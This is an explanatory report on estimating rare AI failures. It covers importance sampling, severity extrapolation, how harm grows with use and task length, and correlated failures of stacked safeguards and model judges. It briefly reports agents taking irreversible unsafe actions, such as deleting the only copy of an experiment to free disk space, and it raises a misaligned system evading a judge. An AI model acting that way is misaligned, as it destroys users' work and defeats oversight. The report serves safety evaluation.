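Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives reply *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After drawing *k* replies from the altered model, the tester calculates

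estimate = (1 ÷ *k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) ÷ *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

The ratio *p* ÷ *q* is the reply's weight. If a reply is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, it counts for only a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because the altered model's probabilities cancel out:

Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × *h*(*x*)

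The right-hand side is the original model's probability of a harmful reply. The cancellation works only if the altered model can give every harmful reply that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies and the altered model once in ten, with every harmful reply 1,000 times as likely as before. About 50 of 500 replies from the altered model will be harmful. Each counts as 0.001 to correct for the increased likelihood, so the estimate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

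Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. However, they compared their estimates with results from 10,000 ordinary replies per query and left out queries where none of those replies was harmful. The comparison therefore can't validate the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

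Because these estimates took less compute, it was practical to test how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Rewriting often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's probability was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the riskiest rewrite. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when other people ask the same thing.

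The method can go badly wrong without visible signs. Suppose a model has two kinds of harmful reply. Kind A has a probability of one in 100,000 and kind B has a probability of nine in 100,000, so the total is one in 10,000. The altered model gives A 10% of the time but B only once in 100,000 replies. In a sample of 1,000, the tester will see about 100 replies of kind A and, 99% of the time, none of kind B. When no B appears, the estimate will be about one in 100,000, a tenth of the true value, and repeating the test will usually give nearly the same answer. In the other 1% of samples, a single B has a weight of 9 and raises the estimate to about 0.9%, roughly 90 times too high, which is why the estimate is still right on average.

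Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express the problem as a formula for the variance of an estimate from *N* replies:

variance = (μ² ÷ *N*) × [(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* + χ² ÷ *r*]

Here μ is the original model's failure rate and *r* is the altered model's. χ² measures how much the relative frequencies of different failures change between the two models, and it is zero if the alteration makes every failure more likely by the same factor. In that case, raising the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in ten would cut the number of replies needed by a factor of about 1,100. Reductions in practice are much smaller, probably in part because χ² is well above zero. Testers also can't reliably measure χ² from their sample, because the failures that contribute most to it are the ones the altered model rarely produces.

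Reichherzer and colleagues found such errors in practice. On longer coding tasks, where a program could be insecure in several ways, some importance-sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low. Another was 11 times too high because one rare failure dominated it. They propose measuring how quickly the failure rate changes as they alter the model, then extending that trend back to the original model. These estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 targets, with rates down to a few in 100,000. But the tests used only one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri similarly extrapolate from a less safe version of a model.

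Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events, down to one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. In the setting that was easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities below one in ten million. Still, 5% of estimates were off by a factor of about 16 or more. They used small models, and their best results were for the appearance of particular pieces of text, which is much easier to define than serious damage caused by an agent.

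Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately inducing severe failures could cause harm during the evaluation itself, for example if an agent can reach real systems. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate replies in stages from the original model rather than an altered one, and spend more of the budget on partial replies that seem likely to end in failure. This still produces failures, so an agent would need an isolated environment with either method.

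### From mild errors to severe ones

Testers might also use common, mild errors to predict rare, severe ones. Seismologists do something similar with earthquakes, since small ones are far more common than large ones and the numbers follow a regular pattern. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, applies this pattern, the Gutenberg–Richter relation, to factual errors by language models:

log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*

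*N*(*m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*. If *b* is 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times as rare. If *b* is 0.6, it makes them only four times as rare, so severe errors are a larger share of the total.

Wang tested 21 open models on a benchmark of 10,000 questions in eight subjects, with five levels of difficulty. Language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication) in half-point steps. Wang then used errors on the two easiest levels to predict how many errors rated 3 or higher each model would make on the two hardest. The predictions were too low by more than a factor of 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models and within that factor for the other four.

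The cause was that harder questions produced more errors at every severity. The slope barely differed, with an average *b* of 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones. If a model makes 100 errors rated at least 1 on 1,000 easy questions, and *b* is 1, it will make about 10 errors rated at least 2 and one rated at least 3. If hard questions multiply all of these counts by five, the model will make five errors rated at least 3 on 1,000 hard questions, but the factor of five can't be estimated from the easy questions.

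Severe errors were more common in the conditions where errors in general were more common, so a tester who used mostly easy questions would have underestimated how often severe errors occur. But this can happen even when difficulty and severity are uncorrelated. In the invented example, hard questions make errors more likely without making the average error worse, so the covariance between failure probability and severity is zero. A positive covariance requires errors on hard questions to be worse as well as more frequent. Wang's slopes don't consistently show that pattern. Severe errors made up a larger share of the fitted tail on hard questions for 10 models and a smaller share for 11.

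The benchmark's design also links difficulty with severity, because the two hardest levels include trap questions that Wang intended to provoke confident fabrication, and the severity scale gives fabrications the highest scores. Human raters classified 71% of the mildest errors as failures to recall a fact and none as fabrications, while they classified 39% of the most severe errors as fabrications. If mild and severe errors have different causes, there is little reason to expect the number of mild errors to predict the number of severe ones accurately.

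Severity here means the size of a factual error, which may have little to do with harm. An invented book can score 4 without hurting anyone, while a slightly wrong drug dose could score much lower and injure a patient. The study therefore shows how factual errors grow with difficulty, but not how harm grows.

Wang's results missed four of the eight pre-registered criteria (targets fixed before the analysis), including two on predicting severe errors. The rank correlation between predicted and observed counts was 0.44, below the required 0.75. The ranking of models by *b* also changed greatly when Wang used a coarser severity scale. The paper also describes the benchmark inconsistently. The stated sizes of the difficulty levels add up to 4,000 questions, and some analyses use only an earlier set of that size.

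The results depend heavily on the *tail cut-off*, the severity above which Wang fits the line. With a separate cut-off for each model, larger models had a smaller *b*, which means that severe errors made up a larger share of their errors. With the same cut-off of 1.5 for every model, the correlation between model size and *b* changed from −0.56 to +0.84.

The paper's main example has the same problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions, but *b* was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral, which suggests that DeepSeek makes more severe errors. However, another table in the paper lists about 4,260 errors rated 3 or higher per million questions for each model. Direct counts are therefore more useful than the slope when a test contains enough severe errors to count.

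*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) reports similar problems with another measure of how quickly severe outcomes become rarer. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, perturbing a model's input seemed to make extremely toxic replies a much larger part of the tail. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of about 30. The toxicity score's upper limit also distorted the results, and Wang's scale has one too.

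### What the estimates depend on

All three approaches need a sample that represents the severe condition. Extreme-value forecasts miss kinds of queries absent from the test, importance sampling covers only the queries the tester chooses, and easy questions didn't reveal how many severe errors the hard ones would produce. Testing severe conditions more often than they occur helps only with the conditions testers know about.

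The judge also has to recognize the failure. If it misses half the failures, the estimated rate will be half the true rate, however many replies the tester generates. False alarms matter more as failures get rarer. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real failure. People can remove these by checking the flagged replies, but they would have to read the unflagged ones to find failures the judge missed. In a pilot of 100 answers, Wang's judges caught every answer a human rater considered severe, but the published rates imply there were only about two such answers. The judges' count of severe answers was also about five times the human's. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harmful behaviour that a judge can't detect.

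Even with a perfect judge, the estimate depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies each model's failure rate by the expected number of queries to predict how many failures will occur. When it broadens the definition of failure to include nonsensical replies or failures to refuse, the models' relative failure rates change.

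The expected harm from a failure depends on its severity as well as its frequency. A rate of one failure in a million may be tolerable if the failure is a rude reply, but not if it is a fatal dose. Severity also affects how cautious the estimate should be. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of proper scoring rules for comparing estimates of rare probabilities, with an adjustable penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. For severe failures, testers would normally want to penalize underestimates more heavily.

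Importance sampling can include severity directly. If graders assign an amount of harm to each failing reply, the tester can replace *h*(*x*) in the formula with that amount to estimate expected harm without safeguards. The tester can also use the weighted replies to estimate expected shortfall, the average harm in a chosen worst fraction of cases. Both estimates are less reliable than a failure rate, because most of the harm could come from a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces.

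## How failure rates and stakes change during use

Even a very large test describes a system only as it was at the time. After release, people may use it more, bring it different problems and give it more access. Without safeguards, the total harm in a month is

total harm = number of cases × failure rate × average severity of the failures

If all three factors grow by 10% a month, total harm grows by 33% a month (1.1³ = 1.331). Over a year, each factor triples and total harm grows about 31-fold. Someone who tracked only the failure rate might see it rise from 1% to 3.1% and conclude that harm had tripled too. Even between quarterly reviews, total harm would more than double.

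Developers usually try to reduce an AI system's failure rate as use grows. But if the volume of use and the average severity of failures each grew by a hypothetical 10% a month, the failure rate would have to fall by about 17% a month to keep total harm constant. After a year, it would have to be about a tenth of its starting level.

A regulator may care most about this total, while a user deciding whether to trust an answer cares about the risk of relying on it, which doesn't depend on how often the system is used.

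### When the mix of cases changes

Expected harm per case can rise even if the system's failure rate in each condition stays the same. The invented system fails on 1% of routine cases, 5% of demanding cases and 30% of crises. If crises rise from 1% to 3% of use and routine cases fall from 90% to 88%, accuracy drops by only 0.6 points, from 98.35% to 97.77%, but expected harm almost triples, from 3.05 to 9.05 units per case.

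The steady system, which fails 2.5% of the time in every condition, would remain just as accurate, but its expected harm would still rise 2.7-fold. Improving the model may not fully offset a rise in the share of crises. If the developer of the first system halved its failure rate in crises to 15% while crises tripled as a share of use, expected harm would still be about 49% higher than before.

The change in the mix of cases is easier to detect than the drop in accuracy. If a tester grades 1,000 random cases before the change and 1,000 after, a 0.6-point drop in accuracy is about the size of the standard error, so it could easily be chance. But the first sample would typically contain 10 crises and the second 30, a difference of more than three standard errors.

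Public data show that ChatGPT's volume of use and mix of users have both changed. In January 2026, Medical Economics (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked a health question each week. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) put health care's share of all messages at more than 5%. ChatGPT has since passed 1 billion users, and use among people over 35 is rising in nearly every country, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. On consumer plans, health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing work tasks in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

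These figures don't establish that high-stakes use is a growing share of the total. Older users may ask serious health questions more often, but they may also ask for recipes more often. OpenAI publishes usage data by topic and user group through the third quarter of 2026, but a topic such as health includes questions about both insurance bills and possible strokes.

One published figure comes closer to measuring severity. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That share would be about 1.2 million people out of 800 million weekly users, or 1.5 million out of a billion. A developer would need to repeat this estimate regularly to know whether the share is changing.

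### The chance of failure over a long task

People can also raise the chance of failure by giving an agent longer tasks. If the chance of failure at each step is *h*, the chance of at least one failure in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

If *h* is 0.1%, the chance is about 1% for a 10-step task and 39% for a 500-step task.

Nagaraj and Lee use this formula for AI agents in finance, but they mistakenly write that doubling the number of steps raises the chance of failure "super-linearly" when *h* is small. If the chance of failure over *T* steps is *P*, the chance over 2*T* steps is 1 − (1 − *P*)², or 2*P* − *P*², which is less than 2*P*. For example, going from 500 steps to 1,000 raises the chance from 39% to 63%. The chance grows more slowly than the number of steps because a step can cause the first failure only if every earlier step succeeded.

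Expected harm can grow faster than the number of steps if longer tasks also have more at stake. Suppose severity is proportional to length. Going from 10 steps to 100 then multiplies the chance of failure by 9.6 and the severity by 10, so expected harm rises about 96-fold.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of failure, *h*, that steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses these assumptions to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to 50%. That length is 69 steps if *h* is 1% and 693 steps if *h* is 0.1%, so reducing *h* to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long. But if users respond by assigning tasks ten times as long, each task is as likely to fail as before, and more may be at stake.

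### Recovery and repeated mistakes

If an agent or its user catches and repairs 90% of failures before they do damage, the rate of unrepaired failures falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and the chance of at least one in 500 steps falls from 39% to about 5%.

How often agents recover from a mistake depends on the kind of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs of AI agents, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each run. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. They recovered 72% of the time in software engineering, where a failing test can reveal an error, but only 19% of the time in computer-use tasks.

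Recovery here means the agent eventually completed the task, even if it did damage along the way. In one run that counted as a success, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. Many occurred late in long runs, as agents deleted files or freed up resources to keep going. This is some evidence that severe failures become more likely as a task goes on, but 65 actions is a small sample, and a language model made the final judgement on each.

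Mistakes tend to follow other mistakes. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the difference may be because agents make more mistakes throughout hard tasks.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models' earlier mistakes can cause later ones. They had models keep a running total of numbers, and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the later answers became. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, didn't have this weakness. The task was much simpler than most agents' work, though, and the models are now old.

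When mistakes cluster like this, the share of wrong steps is a poor estimate of *h*. With the software engineering figures, about 4.8% of steps in a long run would be wrong, but the chance of a new mistake after a correct step is only 3.0%. Over 28 steps, the average length of the software runs, a rate of 4.8% predicts at least one mistake in 75% of runs, while a rate of 3.0% predicts at least one in 57%. Testers should estimate *h* from first mistakes.

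Users may also discover a mistake long after the agent made it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early but its symptoms appeared much later. In a longer session, the agent can do more work that depends on the error before anyone notices.

### Does the risk rise or fall within a task?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how success rates fall as tasks get longer, based on the time a human would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time might explain the data. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) concludes instead that this chance probably falls during a task, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found this pattern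 for every model.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't establish this, because differences in difficulty between tasks would produce the same curves. Suppose the chance of failure per step is 0.1% on half of the tasks and 2% on the other half. The average at the first step is 1.05%. After 100 steps, most of the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to about 0.34%, even though the risk hasn't changed within any task.

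Zhao tried to separate the two explanations by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the chance of failure is constant within a task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the chance of failure falls as the task goes on, two one-hour runs should both succeed less often than one two-hour run, because the agent has to get through the riskier first hour twice.

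None of Zhao's main results clearly showed that the chance of failure falls as an agent works. For the five most capable models in METR's earlier data, the results suggested that it rises. In the newer data, this pattern was no longer clear for any of the ten most capable models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that human completion time captures any way in which longer tasks are harder for AI systems. Developers therefore have no good reason to assume that an agent becomes safer the longer it works without failing.

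The effect of task length also varies by field. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished work. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take at least two hours. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

### How much autonomy people give agents

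Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people use agents outside tests. It analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (individual actions, such as running code or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

The median time Claude Code worked before stopping stayed near 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and choice of tasks mattered as well as the models' abilities. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat, possibly because many new users had joined.

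People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. Intervening this way may work well for correcting a bad plan, but it can't restore a file the agent has already deleted.

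For customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If agents fail more often on complex tasks, people are less involved where mistakes are more likely.

Greater autonomy doesn't have to mean more failures. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Only 0.8% of the customers' tool calls appeared to be irreversible, although the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If such actions were spread evenly, a task with 50 tool calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one, but they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as emailing customers.

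The researchers also had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings within groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The clearest exception among the published examples was hiding code that steals access keys, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. However, Anthropic believes many of the riskiest cases were security tests.

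This suggests that people give agents less freedom where mistakes would do more harm. But Anthropic says the ratings are useful for comparing actions and aren't precise measurements, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether an action was real or simulated. An average rating can also hide a few very dangerous actions in a mostly harmless group. The study of customers' agents didn't measure how often they failed, so it can't show whether failure rates and stakes rise together.

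The data end in early 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a later switch to automatic approval on most plans, with a classifier that tries to block irreversible or destructive actions.

### Signs of distress spread over a conversation

The stakes can also rise within a single conversation as a user reveals more. Peart and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, used more than 7,400 conversations to test whether AI models detect this. A simulated user asked for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, over 21 turns. In some conversations, the user also mentioned five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep and a loss of appetite. No single sign was meant to indicate a crisis.

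The researchers put all five signs in the last message or spread them over turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. For each of nine scenarios, two mental health support workers decided how strongly a model should respond, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. If they disagreed, the researchers used the weaker response as the standard.

| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
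|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

All six models did worse when the signs were spread out, although the support workers expected almost the same responses in both cases. A test that put all the signs in one message would therefore underestimate how often these models fail people who reveal their problems gradually. For GPT-5.5, the measured failure rate would be 41% instead of 97%.

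The low scores don't mean that the models usually ignored the user. GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71% of the conversations where the signs were spread out, but in eight of the nine scenarios the standard required more than a gentle suggestion. The researchers also graded only the reply to the last message, so a model got no credit for urging the user to get help at turn 16 if it didn't repeat the advice in that reply.

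A Claude model graded the replies, which could have biased the grades in favour of the two Claude models, but its grades agreed closely with a researcher's on a sample of 80. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and gave them no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), so the consumer versions may behave differently.

All the conversations had 21 turns when the researchers graded them, so the comparison doesn't show that models get worse as conversations get longer. Peart and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Kalinich and colleagues, who inserted suicidal statements at different points in therapy transcripts and found that models flagged the statements less reliably when they came later.

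Developers have also reported large improvements in how models respond to explicit signs of distress. OpenAI says GPT-5's compliance with the company's rules for responding to delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. Peart and colleagues argue that because the distress in such tests is explicit, the results don't establish how models respond when it emerges gradually.

### What to track after release

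Developers should track the number of cases and the share in each condition, since a change in either can raise total harm while the failure rate stays the same. For agents, they should count tasks and actions as well as users, because one user may start running hundreds of tasks a day. If they change the classifier that sorts cases into conditions, they should also run the new version on a sample of old cases so that they don't mistake a change in the classifier for a change in use.

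Evaluators should record what agents have permission to do, including which accounts they can reach, how much they can spend and how often they act without approval. A new default setting can change the severity of failures for millions of users in a day, even if the model stays the same. Evaluators should also count irreversible actions per task as well as per action.

The longest sessions matter more than those of median length. In Anthropic's data, the median session length barely changed while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled. Graders should read long sessions from the beginning, since the last message may not reveal an early mistake or a gradual change in the user's situation.

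Developers should estimate the failure rate separately for each condition, with enough graded cases from the severe ones. They should also measure how often severe conditions, broad permissions and very long sessions occur together. They can't calculate this from how often each one occurs separately, because the three may be related.

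## When safeguards fail in the same conditions

Developers can respond to rising stakes by adding safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers and a second model that reviews whatever gets past the filter. If each would miss 5% of bad answers, both would miss only 0.25%, provided they fail independently. That means the reviewer is equally likely to miss a bad answer whether or not the filter missed it. Multiplying failure rates also lets developers claim rates that are too low to check. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases would both fail once in a million if they fail independently, and confirming that directly would take about three million cases without a joint failure.

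### Two safeguards with the same weakness

Suppose that 95% of cases are easy for both safeguards and 5% are hard, and that the two fail independently within each group.

| Condition | Share of cases | Each safeguard fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 5% | 62% | 38.4% |
| All cases | 100% | 5% | 1.96% |

Each safeguard fails in 5% of cases overall, but both fail in 1.96% of cases, almost eight times the 0.25% expected if they failed independently. About 98% of the joint failures are in hard cases. The second safeguard fails in 39% of the cases where the first has failed, because most of those cases are hard.

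The main system may also fail more often in the same cases. Suppose it gives a bad answer in 1% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and a bad answer in a hard case does 100 times as much harm. The two safeguards then stop 76% of its bad answers, not the 99.75% expected from multiplying their miss rates. They prevent only 62% of the expected harm, because most of the bad answers they miss are severe.

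### Why separate development isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived a general formula for this effect in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were studying *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped that if the teams didn't communicate, their programs would fail independently.

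Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input *x*. This is the input's difficulty, averaged over possible programs. If an engineer picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

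The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second term, the variance, can't be negative, so multiplying the rates underestimates joint failure unless every input is equally difficult. In the example, the first term is 0.25% and the variance is 1.71%, so the joint failure rate is 1.96%. The formula averages over all the pairs that teams might produce, so a particular pair can do better or worse.

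Differences in difficulty between inputs can make a majority vote much less reliable, even when no input is very difficult. Eckhardt and Lee gave a hypothetical case in which programs fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varies, it would take seventeen programs to get below that rate.

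Majority voting can also make failures more common in the hardest cases. If three safeguards like those in the example vote, and the vote fails when at least two of them fail, the overall failure rate falls from 5% to 3.5%. But in hard cases it rises from 62% to 68%, because each safeguard fails more often than not. A developer who looked only at the average failure rate would think the vote had made the system safer.

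### Safeguards with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. What is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each has its own difficulty function. The same derivation gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if each safeguard tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose safeguard A fails in 62% of one group of cases and safeguard B fails in 62% of a separate group. Each group makes up 5% of all cases, and each safeguard fails in 2% of the cases outside its own group. Both still fail 5% of the time overall, but they fail together in only 0.16% of cases, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. In the cases that are hard for A, the joint failure rate is 1.2%, compared with 38% if the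 same cases were equally hard for B.

It is hard to know in advance that two methods will complement each other like this. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warned that a more diverse pair can be worse if the second method is much less reliable than the first.

Still, a developer can accept a much less reliable second safeguard if it has a different weakness. If the first safeguard fails in 5% of cases, adding one that fails in 30% of cases, regardless of how hard they are for the first, would reduce joint failures to 1.5%. That is better than adding another safeguard with the first one's weakness and 5% failure rate. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues on similar grounds that researchers should often prioritize safety techniques whose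 failures are less correlated with those of existing ones, even if they fail more often.

### Programs written by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether AI agents produce programs that fail independently. They repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 students separately wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students' programs failed together far more often than expected by chance.

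Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, tried to write the same program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 programs on a million random cases. In 429 of those cases, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

That ratio of 3.7 probably understates the problem, because one unusually bad program raised the number of shared failures expected by chance. It failed on 10,469 cases, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected shared failures. Among the programs written in Pascal, two or more failed together on 419 cases, compared with fewer than three expected.

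Many of the programs made the same mistake. Two of the specification's conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Among pairs of programs in different languages that each had at least one failure, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same cases.

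Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and they conclude that this redundancy is useful. But much of the improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting did little to correct the shared mistake. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases because at least two of their three members were wrong in the same way.

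The experiment used one specification and random inputs, so it can't show whether the shared failures would be unusually harmful. But it suggests that safeguards built from the same written policy could share its gaps, even if different models or companies build them.

### When the safeguards are language models

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they judge other systems' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. The ten therefore provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

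*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. As *n* grows, this approaches 1 ÷ *r*, so even an unlimited number of similarly correlated judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Using more accurate models may not make their failures more independent. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among highly accurate judges, including those from different companies, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors. A pair of more accurate models may well fail together less often, since each fails less often, but multiplying their failure rates will underestimate their joint failure rate by a larger factor.

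Using different types of judge doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialized judging models. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that one of the specialized models made confidently, so combining the two types improved accuracy only slightly.

### What can be said without knowing the dependence

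If nobody has measured how two safeguards fail together, the *Fréchet bounds* give the range of possible joint failure rates:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

Two safeguards can both fail only in cases where the first one fails, so their joint failure rate can't exceed the first one's. If each fails in 5% of cases, the joint rate is between 0% and 5%. A cautious developer would assume 5%, which means assuming the second safeguard adds no protection.

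Adding more safeguards doesn't lower this bound. If ten safeguards each fail in 5% of cases, multiplying their failure rates gives a joint rate of about one in ten trillion, but the upper bound is still 5%. If all ten had the weakness in the example and failed independently within each condition, they would all fail in about one case in 2,400.

Failure rates for each condition can narrow the range. In the example, each safeguard works in 38% of hard cases, so together they cover at most 76%. Both must fail in at least 24% of hard cases, or 1.2% of all cases. A developer who knew only these separate rates could rule out the 0.25% figure without knowing how the two safeguards' failures are related within each condition.

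### When every step has to work

Positive dependence has the opposite effect in a chain of required steps, where the task fails if any step does. For two steps,

P(at least one fails) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − P(both fail)

When a task needs every step to succeed, fewer tasks fail if the steps tend to fail together. If the two components in the example were required steps instead of safeguards, at least one would fail in 8.04% of cases, compared with 9.75% if they failed independently.

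That lower average can still be misleading. At least one step would fail in 86% of hard cases, compared with 9.75% if each of the two steps failed 5% of the time in every condition. If the hard cases are also the severe ones, the chain with fewer failures overall can do much more harm.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this dependence in a two-step system for detecting network attacks. A language model first classified the traffic, then identified the variant of the attack. A step failed if its set of plausible labels didn't include the correct one. Across six models, the average correlation between the steps' failures was close to zero on one dataset and 0.58 on the other.

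To find out why, Li paired the first step from one model with the second step from another. On the dataset where the correlation was strong, it stayed at about 0.51 whether the two steps used the same model or different ones, but it disappeared when Li shuffled the cases so that the two steps no longer worked on the same one. The difficulty model predicts this, since some cases were hard for every model. So if a developer used two such models as safeguards for each other on these cases, their failures would probably not be independent even if the models were different.

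### Testing safeguards together

Testers should collect bad answers from the main system, run every safeguard on each one, and count how many get past all the safeguards. In the example, both safeguards fail in 1.96% of all cases, but 24% of the system's bad answers get past both, because most bad answers occur in hard cases. The second safeguard should also check answers that the first has blocked. Otherwise, testers won't know whether the second would have caught them if the first had failed.

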